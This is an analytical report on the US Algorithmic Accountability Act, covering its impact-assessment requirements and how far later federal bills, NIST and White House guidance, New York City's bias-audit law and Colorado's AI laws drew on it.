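# The Influence of Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act on Later AI Governance

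## What the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that Congress has never passed, would make large companies study how their automated systems affect people, before and after they deploy those systems. It covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. A company would keep the full study, called an impact assessment, on file and send a summary each year to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency.

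The bill's House sponsor, Yvette Clarke, is a Democrat from Brooklyn who has served in Congress since 2007 and sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where each House version has gone first. Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey, also Democrats, lead it in the Senate. When Wyden introduced the first Senate version on April 10, 2019, he said in a floor statement that it was prompted by "a flood of news reports and investigations" about algorithms gone wrong, though he named no particular case (Wyden, 2019). He complained that companies did far too little to find out whether their systems discriminated.

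That version died in committee in both chambers. Clarke had 31 cosponsors for it, according to ProPublica's *H.R.2231* (2019), and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists its last action as a referral to a House subcommittee the day after introduction. The sponsors introduced a rewritten bill in February 2022, with more than 30 House cosponsors from the start, but it also stayed in committee. Wyden's 2023 version had 11 Senate cosponsors and also died in committee. In 2025, Wyden introduced the Senate bill on June 25 with seven cosponsors, and Clarke introduced the House bill on September 19 with 21, according to the House bill's official record. Clarke had 30 cosponsors by the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), but neither chamber's committee had acted. Every cosponsor in these counts is a Democrat. Both bills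 lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Which companies and which decisions

Size decides most of the question of who must comply. Under the official text of U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), a company that uses software to make critical decisions is a covered entity if it meets any one of these tests:

- it averaged more than $50 million in yearly gross receipts over the past three tax years, or had more than $250 million in equity value;
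- it uses identifying information about more than a million consumers, households or devices to develop or deploy such systems;
- a company that meets either test substantially owns or controls it.

The thresholds are much lower for developers. The bill covers a company that sells or licenses a system if it has $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value and expects a customer above the larger thresholds to use the system for critical decisions. The dollar amounts rise with inflation, and a company that falls below them remains covered for three more years. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*, a summary of the 2025 House bill, gives the same two tiers.

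The company must also fall within the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks and government agencies. A mortgage broker would have to assess its lending software, but a bank would not.

The 2023 text defines a critical decision as one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services, or on their cost or terms. The FTC can add other areas of comparable weight. The list omits criminal justice, although both Wyden in 2019 and Clarke in 2022 spoke of algorithms that send people to jail or prison. The bill covers any system that computes a result used as a basis for a decision, whether or not it involves machine learning. A process is therefore still covered if a human signs off on the software's score.

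### The assessment, worked through on a hiring tool

Suppose an employer with $80 million in annual revenue buys software to screen job applicants and uses it on 200 men and 100 women. The software passes 100 of the men (50%) and 35 of the women (35%). The human screeners who previously did the job passed 50% of men and 30% of women.

| Screening method | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio |
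|---|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Software | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |

The impact ratio here is the women's pass rate divided by the men's, so equal pass rates would give 1.00. The software shows a gap, but a smaller one than before.

The employer would have to assess the tool because it is above the $50 million threshold and hiring is a critical decision. If the vendor had $6 million in revenue, it would also have to assess the tool. The steps below follow the Senate text of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The FTC would have two years to turn them into detailed rules, which would take effect two years later.

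Before switching on the software, the employer would evaluate the process being replaced. The evaluation would describe how the human screeners worked, any known harm or failure in their decisions, and what the employer hopes to gain from the change. The ratio of 0.60 belongs in this evaluation. Without it, a reader would see only that the software passes women less often than men, and might conclude that automation had created the problem. Because the evaluation would cover only "known" harm, an employer that had never counted its screeners' decisions by sex could say that it knew of none.

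The employer would also have to consult its own staff and independent outsiders, such as advocates for the affected groups, as often as necessary and to the extent possible. It would have to record whom it consulted and when, any financial or legal ties to them, which of their recommendations it used, and why it rejected the rest.

The employer would then test the system and keep testing it. It would check how much personal data the system holds, for how long, and how securely, but most of the testing would concern performance. The employer would record what it regards as success, how the software performed in trials and in real use, and how the two compare. It would also evaluate "differential performance" by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, and by combinations of these, wherever it has the information. If it inferred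 a characteristic from a proxy such as a ZIP Code, it would document that too.

The employer would therefore record the 50% and 35% pass rates, or similar figures. The bill does not define differential performance, so the employer might compare pass rates, as in the table, or how often the software rejects qualified men and qualified women. These two measures can give opposite results. The bill also does not prescribe a sample size or a test of statistical significance. If the human screeners had also seen 100 women, the improvement from 0.60 to 0.70 would reflect a difference of only five people, which chance alone could easily produce.

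The requirements for data records are the most detailed. The employer would document where the system's data came from and under what license, how anyone labeled or cleaned it, whether the people in it gave informed consent, how well it represents the applicants, and what alternatives the employer considered. Only the vendor has much of this information, and the bill would require FTC rules to take that into account. A company that cannot complete a step could instead record what it tried and why it failed. Accepted reasons include a lack of demographic data "too sensitive to collect, infer, or store." This allowance is sensible, but it means an employer with no data on its applicants' race could file an assessment without any comparison by race.

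The bill would require the employer to assess whether applicants get clear notice of the software, whether they can opt out, what explanation they receive (including which factors, if changed, would have reversed the result), and whether they can contest a rejection. An employer with no appeal procedure would have to record that it has none. The employer would also keep a record of complaints and their outcomes. But, as Legisletter points out, the bill does not itself give applicants a right to notice, an opt-out, an explanation, or an appeal.

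The bill comes closest to regulating outcomes in its mitigation requirement. A company must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate, in a timely manner" any likely material negative impact with legal or similarly significant effects. If it leaves an impact in place, it must record why, including the non-discriminatory and compelling interest at stake and why no other means would serve that interest. It is not clear that the employer could meet this duty by showing that its software did better than its human screeners, because the duty applies to any such harm the new process causes. The employer might adjust the software, look for the factor that puts women at a disadvantage, or withdraw the tool, and it would document each step.

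The bill sets no minimum score like the four-fifths threshold in the 1978 federal employee-selection guidelines, which treated an impact ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.70 or even 0.60 would not by itself put the employer in breach, though employment-discrimination law would still apply. The employer would breach the bill by failing to measure, to report, or to try to fix any problems the measurements revealed.

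### What the FTC and the public would see

The company would have to keep the full assessment for three years after it retires the system. It would send the FTC only a summary report, first before deploying a new system and then every year. The report would include the test results, the evaluation of differences between groups, the harms the company identified and what it did about them. After filing the first report, the company could use the system without waiting for the FTC's approval.

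The FTC would use these reports to build a public repository that anyone could search and download, and would update it every quarter. The required entries contain much less than the reports. They must give the company's name, the decision the system helps make, any uses the company has publicly ruled out, the data sources, the type of performance metrics, and a link to any procedure for appeal or opting out, but not group results. A woman rejected by the software could learn from the repository that the employer screens applicants with software and what type of metrics it uses to measure the software's performance. She would not find the 0.70 there unless the FTC or the employer chose to publish it. The FTC's annual report would give only aggregate statistics and anonymized lessons.

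The bill would treat a violation like a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which can lead to civil penalties. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents. The bill would not create a right for individuals to sue, and it would leave state and local laws in force. It would also give the FTC 75 more staff, with at least 50 in a new Bureau of Technology and 25 in its consumer-protection enforcement division.

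### How the text changed

Many of these requirements date from 2022. The 2019 bill applied to "high-risk" systems, and *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Center for Data Innovation, 2019) criticized that category as too broad. The definition was also somewhat circular, because a system could be high-risk if it might contribute to bias, which is what an assessment is meant to find out. In later versions, coverage depends on the kind of decision involved, which a company can determine without any testing.

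The other large change concerns public disclosure. The 2019 bill let each company choose whether to publish its assessment. The 2022 version added the annual summary reports and the repository, the first of its kind at the FTC, according to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2022). Clarke's office said that the sponsors revised the bill after talking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups, and that they also clarified which algorithms and companies it covered.

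The House and Senate texts diverged in 2025. The Senate kept the term "automated decision system", while the official title of the House's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* refers to "certain algorithms". *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, a section-by-section summary from Congress Docket, explains that the House's new term, "covered algorithm", means a process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques and affects consequential actions, whether by creating products, ranking information, making decisions or helping people make them. The employer's résumé software would probably fall under both texts. If the employer scored applicants with a simple points formula in a spreadsheet, the Senate bill would still apply, but the House bill might not. The House definition explicitly includes ranking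 and the creation of products, while the Senate's depends on whether a result serves as a basis for a decision. The assessment steps, repository and enforcement provisions look much the same in both.

The House wording closely resembles the definition of "covered algorithm" in the *AI Civil Rights Act*, a separate bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024. Both list the same activities in the same order. Markey's bill came first, so if either bill drew on the other, Clarke's probably drew on Markey's.

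### Older sources of the idea

Impact assessments are older than Clarke, Wyden and Booker's bill. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement, covering the expected effects and the alternatives, before they undertake major projects. An agency that has done the study properly may still go ahead with a harmful project. The bill imposes much the same duty to investigate and record the findings, but also requires an attempt at mitigation.

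The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is a nearer source. Article 35 requires a "data protection impact assessment" when an organization's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 22 gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The bill's wording resembles both. The 2019 version required companies to conduct "data protection impact assessments" as well as assessments of automated decision systems. *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the data protection assessments among the bill's key requirements. It reports that the bill defines them as studies of how far an information system protects the privacy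 and security of the personal information it processes. The bill's later definition of a critical decision includes the phrase "similarly significant effect", which is close to Article 22's wording, but the bill grants no similar right.

In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applied the idea to government algorithms. Its report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and colleagues, proposed that public agencies disclose their automated decision systems, assess them for bias, open them to outside researchers, take public comment and give people a way to challenge decisions. The bill applies a similar procedure to private companies, but without the public comment period or access for outside researchers.

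The bill's older sources make it harder to show that a later law drew on the bill itself. The strongest evidence is borrowed text, such as a distinctive definition or list that reappears in nearly the same words in a later document. An acknowledgement by the drafters in a footnote, hearing or press release establishes that they knew the bill and used it, but often not which provision they used. Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence. A law that requires impact assessments for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" may have taken both ideas from Clarke's bill, but its drafters could as easily have found them in the GDPR. Resemblance is stronger evidence when the older sources have no counterpart, as with a yearly summary filed with a consumer-protection agency.

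## Congress, NIST and the White House

The influence of Clarke's bill on later measures is best documented for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in the House in June 2022. ADPPA was a general consumer-privacy bill, but its section 207 would also have required companies to assess some of their algorithms. In *Obligations to assess*, Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) wrote that ADPPA "directly incorporates" many of the assessment components in Clarke's bill, and they expected the two measures to affect developers in similar ways. Moss and Metcalf had already published research on impact assessments, which gives this judgment some credibility. But the three discussed ADPPA in only one paragraph, added after they had drafted the article, and did not compare the provisions. A comparison shows a looser relationship than "directly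 incorporates" suggests.

### Section 207 beside the bill

*House Report 117-669* contains the text that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved. That text required a "large data holder" to assess any algorithm that used personal data and posed a "consequential risk of harm." The term covered companies with at least $250 million in yearly revenue that handled data on more than five million people or devices, including sensitive data on more than 200,000.

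The company would describe the algorithm's design, purpose, training data and outputs, assess whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and describe what the company was doing to reduce potential harm. The listed harms included harm to minors, harm in access to housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance or credit, and disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Besides groups defined by race, sex, religion and disability, the list covered people registered with a particular political party, whom the bill's list leaves out. A second duty, which applied to companies of any size, was to evaluate the design and training data of any algorithm they had knowingly built for consequential decisions before releasing it.

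The best sign that ADPPA drew on the bill is that both would have companies report on their algorithms every year to a consumer-protection agency, which neither the GDPR nor US environmental law requires. ADPPA would have given the FTC the whole assessment within 30 days of its completion, while the bill requires only a summary. It would have given the public less than the bill does, because it had no repository and let each company decide whether to publish a summary, much as the 2019 version of the bill had left publication to the company.

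Other parts of the bill have no equivalent in section 207 of ADPPA, which did not require companies to consult outsiders, to check whether people could contest a decision, or to compare the algorithm with the process it replaced. Mayer Brown's *The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) describes an earlier text that would have required companies to explain why the algorithm was superior to a non-automated process, but the committee's text left that out.

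ADPPA was much narrower. It would not have required the employer with the résumé software to compare the software's impact ratio of 0.70 with the human screeners' 0.60. The employer's $80 million in revenue would fall far below the threshold for a large data holder, and ADPPA excluded data about job applicants anyway.

Section 207 also appears to draw on sources other than Clarke's bill. Its phrase about necessity and proportionality follows Article 35 of the GDPR almost word for word. A privacy bill introduced in Congress in 2020 already had a section on "Algorithm bias, detection, and mitigation," followed by one on digital forgeries, a subject that ADPPA also covers. In its explanation of ADPPA, the committee does not mention Clarke's bill. It refers to companies that had started assessing their algorithms voluntarily, and argues that many large companies were still deploying risky ones.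 Clarke sat on the committee, so its members almost certainly knew of her bill. They probably took the general duty and the FTC's role from it, or from the debate it had started, and wrote most of the requirements afresh.

### Why civil-rights groups wanted more

The American Civil Liberties Union wrote to the committee two days before its vote. The ACLU (2022) welcomed section 207 overall, partly because it banned the discriminatory use of personal data, which Clarke's bill does not do. But the ACLU wanted companies to publish detailed summaries of their assessments. It also pointed out that people could sue over discrimination but not over a company's failure to do an assessment. It was also concerned that excluding job applicants' data left people without protection against discriminatory hiring software. It was unclear whether the vendors of such software would have to assess it at all.

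In *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*, the newsletter The Nexus of Privacy objected most strongly to the loss of outside auditors. Earlier drafts of ADPPA told companies to use an independent auditor or researcher "to the extent possible," a weaker requirement than the newsletter implied, and the committee's version dropped the clause. The newsletter cited reports that the software industry had lobbied for the change. It held up Clarke's bill as an example of how assessments could work if "done right," but that bill does not require an outside auditor either. It leaves the company in charge of the assessment and mentions independent auditing only as one way to consult stakeholders. ADPPA's clause still went further than Clarke's bill, and dropping it removed one of the few checks on companies that wanted to assess themselves favorably.

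The committee approved ADPPA by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The main obstacle was that it would have overridden most state privacy laws, including California's. Both votes against it came from California members. The committee had already rejected, by 48 votes to 8, an amendment from Anna Eshoo of California that would have let states keep stronger protections. According to The Nexus of Privacy, California's governor, attorney general, legislative leaders and privacy agency wrote to House leaders to object. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who decided which bills reached the floor, was also from California.

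Business groups, by contrast, complained that ADPPA would leave too many state laws in place, as Mayer Brown noted in October. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), as reported to the House, is dated December 30, 2022, four days before that Congress ended. The duty to assess algorithms had little to do with the bill's failure. Fifty-three members of both parties had accepted that duty as part of a larger bargain, far more support than it has ever attracted alone.

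### Two successors

The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) revived the provision in April 2024. Its first draft kept the impact assessments for large data holders and the evaluations for developers, as Andrews reported in *How the proposed APRA could impact AI*. It also added a right to opt out of algorithms that make consequential decisions or help people make them, whereas Clarke's bill requires a company only to assess whether it offers an opt-out. David Brody, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, called the new right one of APRA's improvements on earlier legislation. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Andrews he wanted the draft to be clearer about how people would learn that an algorithm was involved and how they could appeal.

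In June 2024 APRA's sponsors removed its sections on civil rights and algorithms to try to win Republican support. They gave up the algorithm assessments that the 2022 coalition had accepted as part of a privacy law. Civil-rights groups then turned against the bill, and the committee cancelled its vote.

In December 2025 Clarke introduced a stronger measure, the House version of the AI Civil Rights Act, with 21 cosponsors. Ed Markey's original, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024), had already combined a ban on discrimination with a duty to assess algorithms. Under the U.S. Congress' *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), developers and deployers would first conduct a preliminary evaluation of whether an algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If it could not, they would send the FTC a record explaining why. If it could, a full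 evaluation would follow, and a developer would have to hire an independent auditor who neither works for the company nor has a financial stake in it. Deployed algorithms would also need yearly assessments. The measure covers policing, courts, elections, immigration and government benefits, which the Algorithmic Accountability Act leaves out.

| | The bill | ADPPA, as approved in committee | AI Civil Rights Act (2025) |
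|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Companies above set sizes | Mainly large data holders | Developers and deployers, with no size threshold in either definition |
| Independent auditor | Optional | Not required | Required where harm is plausible |
| Ban on discrimination | No | Yes, in the use of personal data | Yes, including disparate impact |
| Lawsuits by individuals | No | For discrimination, but not for a missing assessment | Yes |

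Under the AI Civil Rights Act's ban, if the résumé software passes women at 0.70 times the rate of men, the employer would have to show that the software is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory purpose. It would still lose if another method could serve that purpose with a smaller gap. Improving on the human screeners' 0.60 would not be enough on its own, because a third method might do better than both. Clarke's bill asks for a similar explanation when a company leaves a harm in place, but only for the record. The AI Civil Rights Act makes the explanation a legal defense, and the employer could lose in court if its explanation is inadequate.

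Markey's measure borrows text from Clarke's bill. Both end their list of covered decisions with a clause that lets the FTC add any other service, program or opportunity with a comparable "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life. The two clauses match almost word for word, and Clarke's predates Markey's first version. Several of Markey's evaluation requirements also follow Clarke's bill, including those on stakeholder consultation, data sources, how well the data represents the people affected, and what to do when demographic data is unavailable.

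But Clarke's bill also borrowed from ADPPA, the privacy bill that supposedly descended from it. Her 2025 House version and the AI Civil Rights Act both use the term "covered algorithm," which ADPPA had already defined in much the same way in 2022.

### Guidance from the executive branch

While these measures stalled, the executive branch issued its own documents on assessing AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, eight months after the sponsors introduced the rewritten bill. It sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It covers systems in government and business that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Under the Blueprint,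 developers and deployers should test these systems before and after deployment and give independent evaluators access to them. The organization should report the results in an algorithmic impact assessment and make it public whenever possible.

The Blueprint is not binding. Like the bill, it covers jobs, credit, housing and health care, and calls for testing across demographic groups. But there is no established link between the two, and in 2018 the AI Now Institute had proposed public assessments with outside access. The Blueprint is closer to that proposal than to the bill on public disclosure and independent evaluation.

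The Blueprint also left companies with a practical problem. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported in late 2022 that the Blueprint relied on impact assessments for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished its guidance. NIST is the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it released its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered in a 2020 law unrelated to Clarke's bill. NIST (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern AI by assigning responsibility, map a system's context and possible effects, measure its risks, and manage them.

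An organization that uses the framework assesses its own systems and decides how far to follow it. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, describes the framework as a voluntary process. It does not require a company to file anything with a regulator. The framework covers AI risks of every kind, including safety and security, so a company could use it for a factory robot that makes no critical decision about anyone.

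NIST's accompanying playbook, a collection of suggested actions, contains the only documented reference to the bill in these executive documents. Its Govern 4.2 entry covers how teams document and communicate the risks and impacts of their systems. According to a copy on myctrl.tools, the entry's reference list includes "H.R. 2231, 116th Cong. (2019)," Clarke's original House bill. The list also includes the AI Now Institute's 2018 report and a 2021 framework on bias from BSA, the software industry's trade association. Elsewhere in the playbook, NIST cites a bank regulator's handbook on model risk and an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office.

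The citation shows that the playbook's compilers knew of the bill and thought it relevant to impact documentation, but not that they took any particular step from it. They cited the 2019 version, which had little of the detailed procedure the sponsors added in 2022. The bill was one item in a broad reading list, and most of the playbook's suggestions would probably be the same without it.

Influence could run the other way if the bill became law. The 2023 text from U.S. Congress would require the FTC to consult NIST's director when writing the assessment rules, and would require companies to test privacy risks in line with any relevant NIST standards. The 2025 House version would also have the FTC share companies' summary reports with NIST to inform future standards, according to Congress Docket. NIST's methods would thus shape the assessments, which would give NIST evidence about how those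 methods work in practice. Colorado's 2024 AI law was tied to NIST more directly, offering a legal defense to companies that followed NIST's framework.

The White House budget office has produced the only binding documents in this group, and they bind federal agencies, which the bill does not cover. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, required agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI that affected people's rights or safety. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data quality. Agencies also had to test the system in realistic conditions and have someone who had not worked on it review the results. For systems that affected rights, they also had to look for discrimination, mitigate it, and consult the communities affected. An agency that could not comply by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or its chief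 AI officer granted a waiver.

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced that memo with M-25-21, which merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI. The new memo still requires testing and an impact assessment, which must still cover effects on privacy and civil rights, but it drops the separate duty to find and mitigate algorithmic discrimination. The assessment survived under an administration hostile to much of its predecessor's AI policy, which suggests that officials of both parties find it useful as a management tool, whatever they think of it as a civil-rights measure.

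One phrase in the memos may come from the bill, either directly or through another text derived from it, but no known citation or statement confirms this. M-24-10 applied to AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on a person's rights or opportunities, and M-25-21 uses a close variant. The bill covers results that serve as "a basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect." The memos' wording is closer to the bill's than to the GDPR's, which lacks the word "material."

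### Voluntary commitments and the next Congress

Clarke wants binding rules. When she introduced the 2025 bill, she objected that corporations "choose to offload the final decision to AI systems" that are often biased, and she promised "meaningful regulations," according to Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2025). She also rejected the idea that safety and equity must come at the expense of innovation. She does not discuss NIST's framework or AI companies' voluntary pledges in her statement, but they would probably not satisfy her. A company that does not want to know whether its software rejects more women than men can decline to use a voluntary framework, even though such a company most needs to be assessed. The bill does allow some voluntary action, since companies too small to be covered could choose to send the FTC a summary report.

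Clarke and Wyden will have to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that opens in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. This improves the bill's political position, since every cosponsor so far has been a Democrat. A committee vote, which no version of the bill has yet received, is a realistic possibility. Passage is much less likely, because the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

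Clarke's bill will also compete with broader bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has promoted her draft omnibus AI bill as a national rulebook to replace a patchwork of state laws. It includes titles on copyright, training data and labeling AI-generated content. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has drafted the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which opens with technical standards, testing and support for NIST.

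The dispute over state law that stopped ADPPA has spread to AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered his advisers to prepare legislation that would override state AI laws in conflict with federal policy. Clarke's bill would leave state laws in place, so it does not help companies that want a single national standard. Clarke may have the best chance of enacting the assessment duty if she attaches it to a law that does override the states, as ADPPA's sponsors tried to do, but that law could also override the state AI laws that already require such assessments.

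## New York City's bias-audit law and Colorado's AI Act

While Clarke's bill stayed in committee, New York City and Colorado passed their own laws on automated decisions. The city has enforced its law, which covers hiring and promotion software, since July 2023. Colorado's much broader 2024 law would have required impact assessments for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care, but the legislature repealed that requirement before any company had to comply.

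### New York City's yearly audit

The City Council passed Local Law 144 as Int. 1894 at the end of 2021. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the law's main duties. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year. It must publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool, or face civil penalties. The notice must also name the qualifications and characteristics the tool considers. Oduro and colleagues explain that candidates can ask what data the employer collected, where it came from and how long the employer will keep it, unless the employer's website already gives this information.

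The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer with the résumé software would publish its ratio of 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the software at 0.70 or even 0.30, though discrimination law would still apply. The city's rules also let employers rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, so the published ratio might not describe this employer's own applicants.

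Clarke's bill would require a much broader study, but the employer would conduct it itself and would not have to publish the 0.70 figure. Under the city's law, an outside auditor calculates that figure and a rejected applicant can look it up, though she would not learn that the human screeners had scored 0.60.

The city's law probably owes little to the 2019 version of the bill, which let companies assess themselves and keep the results private. The law's impact ratio comes from the 1978 federal employee-selection guidelines. The city had also taken up the subject before Clarke did, with a 2018 law that set up a task force on the algorithms its own agencies used. Oduro and colleagues discuss Int. 1894 and the 2022 bill as examples of a trend toward documenting the effects of algorithms, but this similarity doesn't show that one borrowed from the other.

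### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers. Rice, Francis and Lamont note in *U.S. State AI Legislation* (2024) that only 18 employers had posted an audit report and only 13 had posted a notice. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law, which covers only software that will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose staff treat the score as one factor among several could decide that it has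 nothing to audit. Clarke's bill would be harder to avoid this way because it covers any result that serves as a basis for a decision. Employers with poor ratios also have the most reason to decide that the city's law does not apply to them, which may help explain why the published ratios look so good.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In his December 2025 audit, he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Because the 17 breaches are unproven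 and the sample is small, they do not give a reliable rate of noncompliance for the city, but they do suggest that the department was missing most of what it could have found.

The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants who do not know that software screened them are unlikely to complain. The FTC would face the same difficulty under Clarke's bill, since a company that never filed a summary report would be missing from the repository. The bill's extra staff would help only if the FTC assigned some of them to look for companies that had not filed.

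### Where Colorado's 2024 law came from

Colorado's law grew out of a group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states who met seven times, starting in the summer of 2023, to learn about AI and coordinate their bills. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, ran its meetings. According to the law blog Byte Back, Maroney and Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, worked on their drafts together. Maroney filed Connecticut's SB 2 in February 2024, and Rodriguez filed SB 24-205 in April, largely following the then-current version of Maroney's bill. The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2, but the House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Colorado's legislature passed its version on May 8, and Governor Jared Polis signed it nine days later.

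The main link between Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* and Clarke's bill is how they define the decisions they cover. The table compares their definitions with the GDPR's.

| | Effect on a person | What the decision concerns |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "legal effects", or a similarly significant effect | Anything, if the decision rests solely on automated processing |
| Clarke's bill: "critical decision" | "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" | Access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, utilities, family planning, finance, health care, housing or legal services |
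| Colorado, 2024: "consequential decision" | "material legal or similarly significant effect" | Provision or denial, or the cost or terms, of education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services |

Colorado's 2021 privacy law, which Rodriguez also sponsored, was a closer model than either for most of the state's list. It lets people opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects," which it defines as the provision or denial of lending, housing, insurance, education, employment, health care, criminal justice, or essential goods and services. The first draft of SB 24-205 also included criminal justice and essential goods and services, as Byte Back reports, but legislators later removed them. The list therefore probably came from Colorado's privacy law, or from similar laws in other states, and the basic phrase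 from the GDPR.

The remaining elements, the word "material" and the reference to "cost or terms," are in Clarke's bill but not in Article 22 or the privacy law's definition. They may have come from the bill, perhaps by way of another state's draft, but no drafter is known to have cited it. Byte Back's history of the drafting does not mention it. Rice and colleagues, whose organization helped convene the working group, say that almost all such state proposals use language inspired by the GDPR. The evidence for Clarke's influence on Colorado's law is therefore weak and concerns only a few words.

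### The assessment that Colorado required

A company using a covered system would have had to assess it every year, and again within 90 days of any major modification. The assessment would have described the system's purpose and benefits, its data and outputs, any measures of its performance, what the company told the people affected, and how it monitored the system. It would also have analyzed any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. As under Clarke's bill, the company would have had to keep its records for three years after it stopped using the system.

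Colorado's act omitted several of the bill's more demanding requirements. The employer with the résumé software would not have had to consult outsiders, evaluate its human screeners or send a yearly summary to a regulator. It would not have had to calculate the 0.70 either, because the law did not prescribe a test. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) contrasts this flexibility with Local Law 144, which critics say imposes undeveloped standards or unsuitable metrics. Civil-society groups worried that the Colorado act gave companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

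Colorado's law went further than Clarke's bill in other ways. It gave companies a duty to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A court would presume that a company had done so if it met the law's requirements, including the assessment, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Rejected applicants would have received the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human, none of which Clarke's bill guarantees. Colorado's law also had no general revenue threshold, though it excused some small businesses from the assessment.

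### Repeal before the first assessment

Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to focus on intentional discrimination instead of unequal results, according to Rice and colleagues. In 2025 the legislature failed to agree on a revision and postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026. A working group that the governor had set up then proposed replacing the law's risk-management duties with disclosure duties, as Boudjalis explains in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*.

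The legislature took a similar course in SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, 2026. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the earlier effort "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law removed the impact assessments, risk-management programs, duty of care and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington.

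Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the employer must tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable." The vendor must tell the employer about the software's known risks and limitations, but neither company has to compare the pass rates of men and women.

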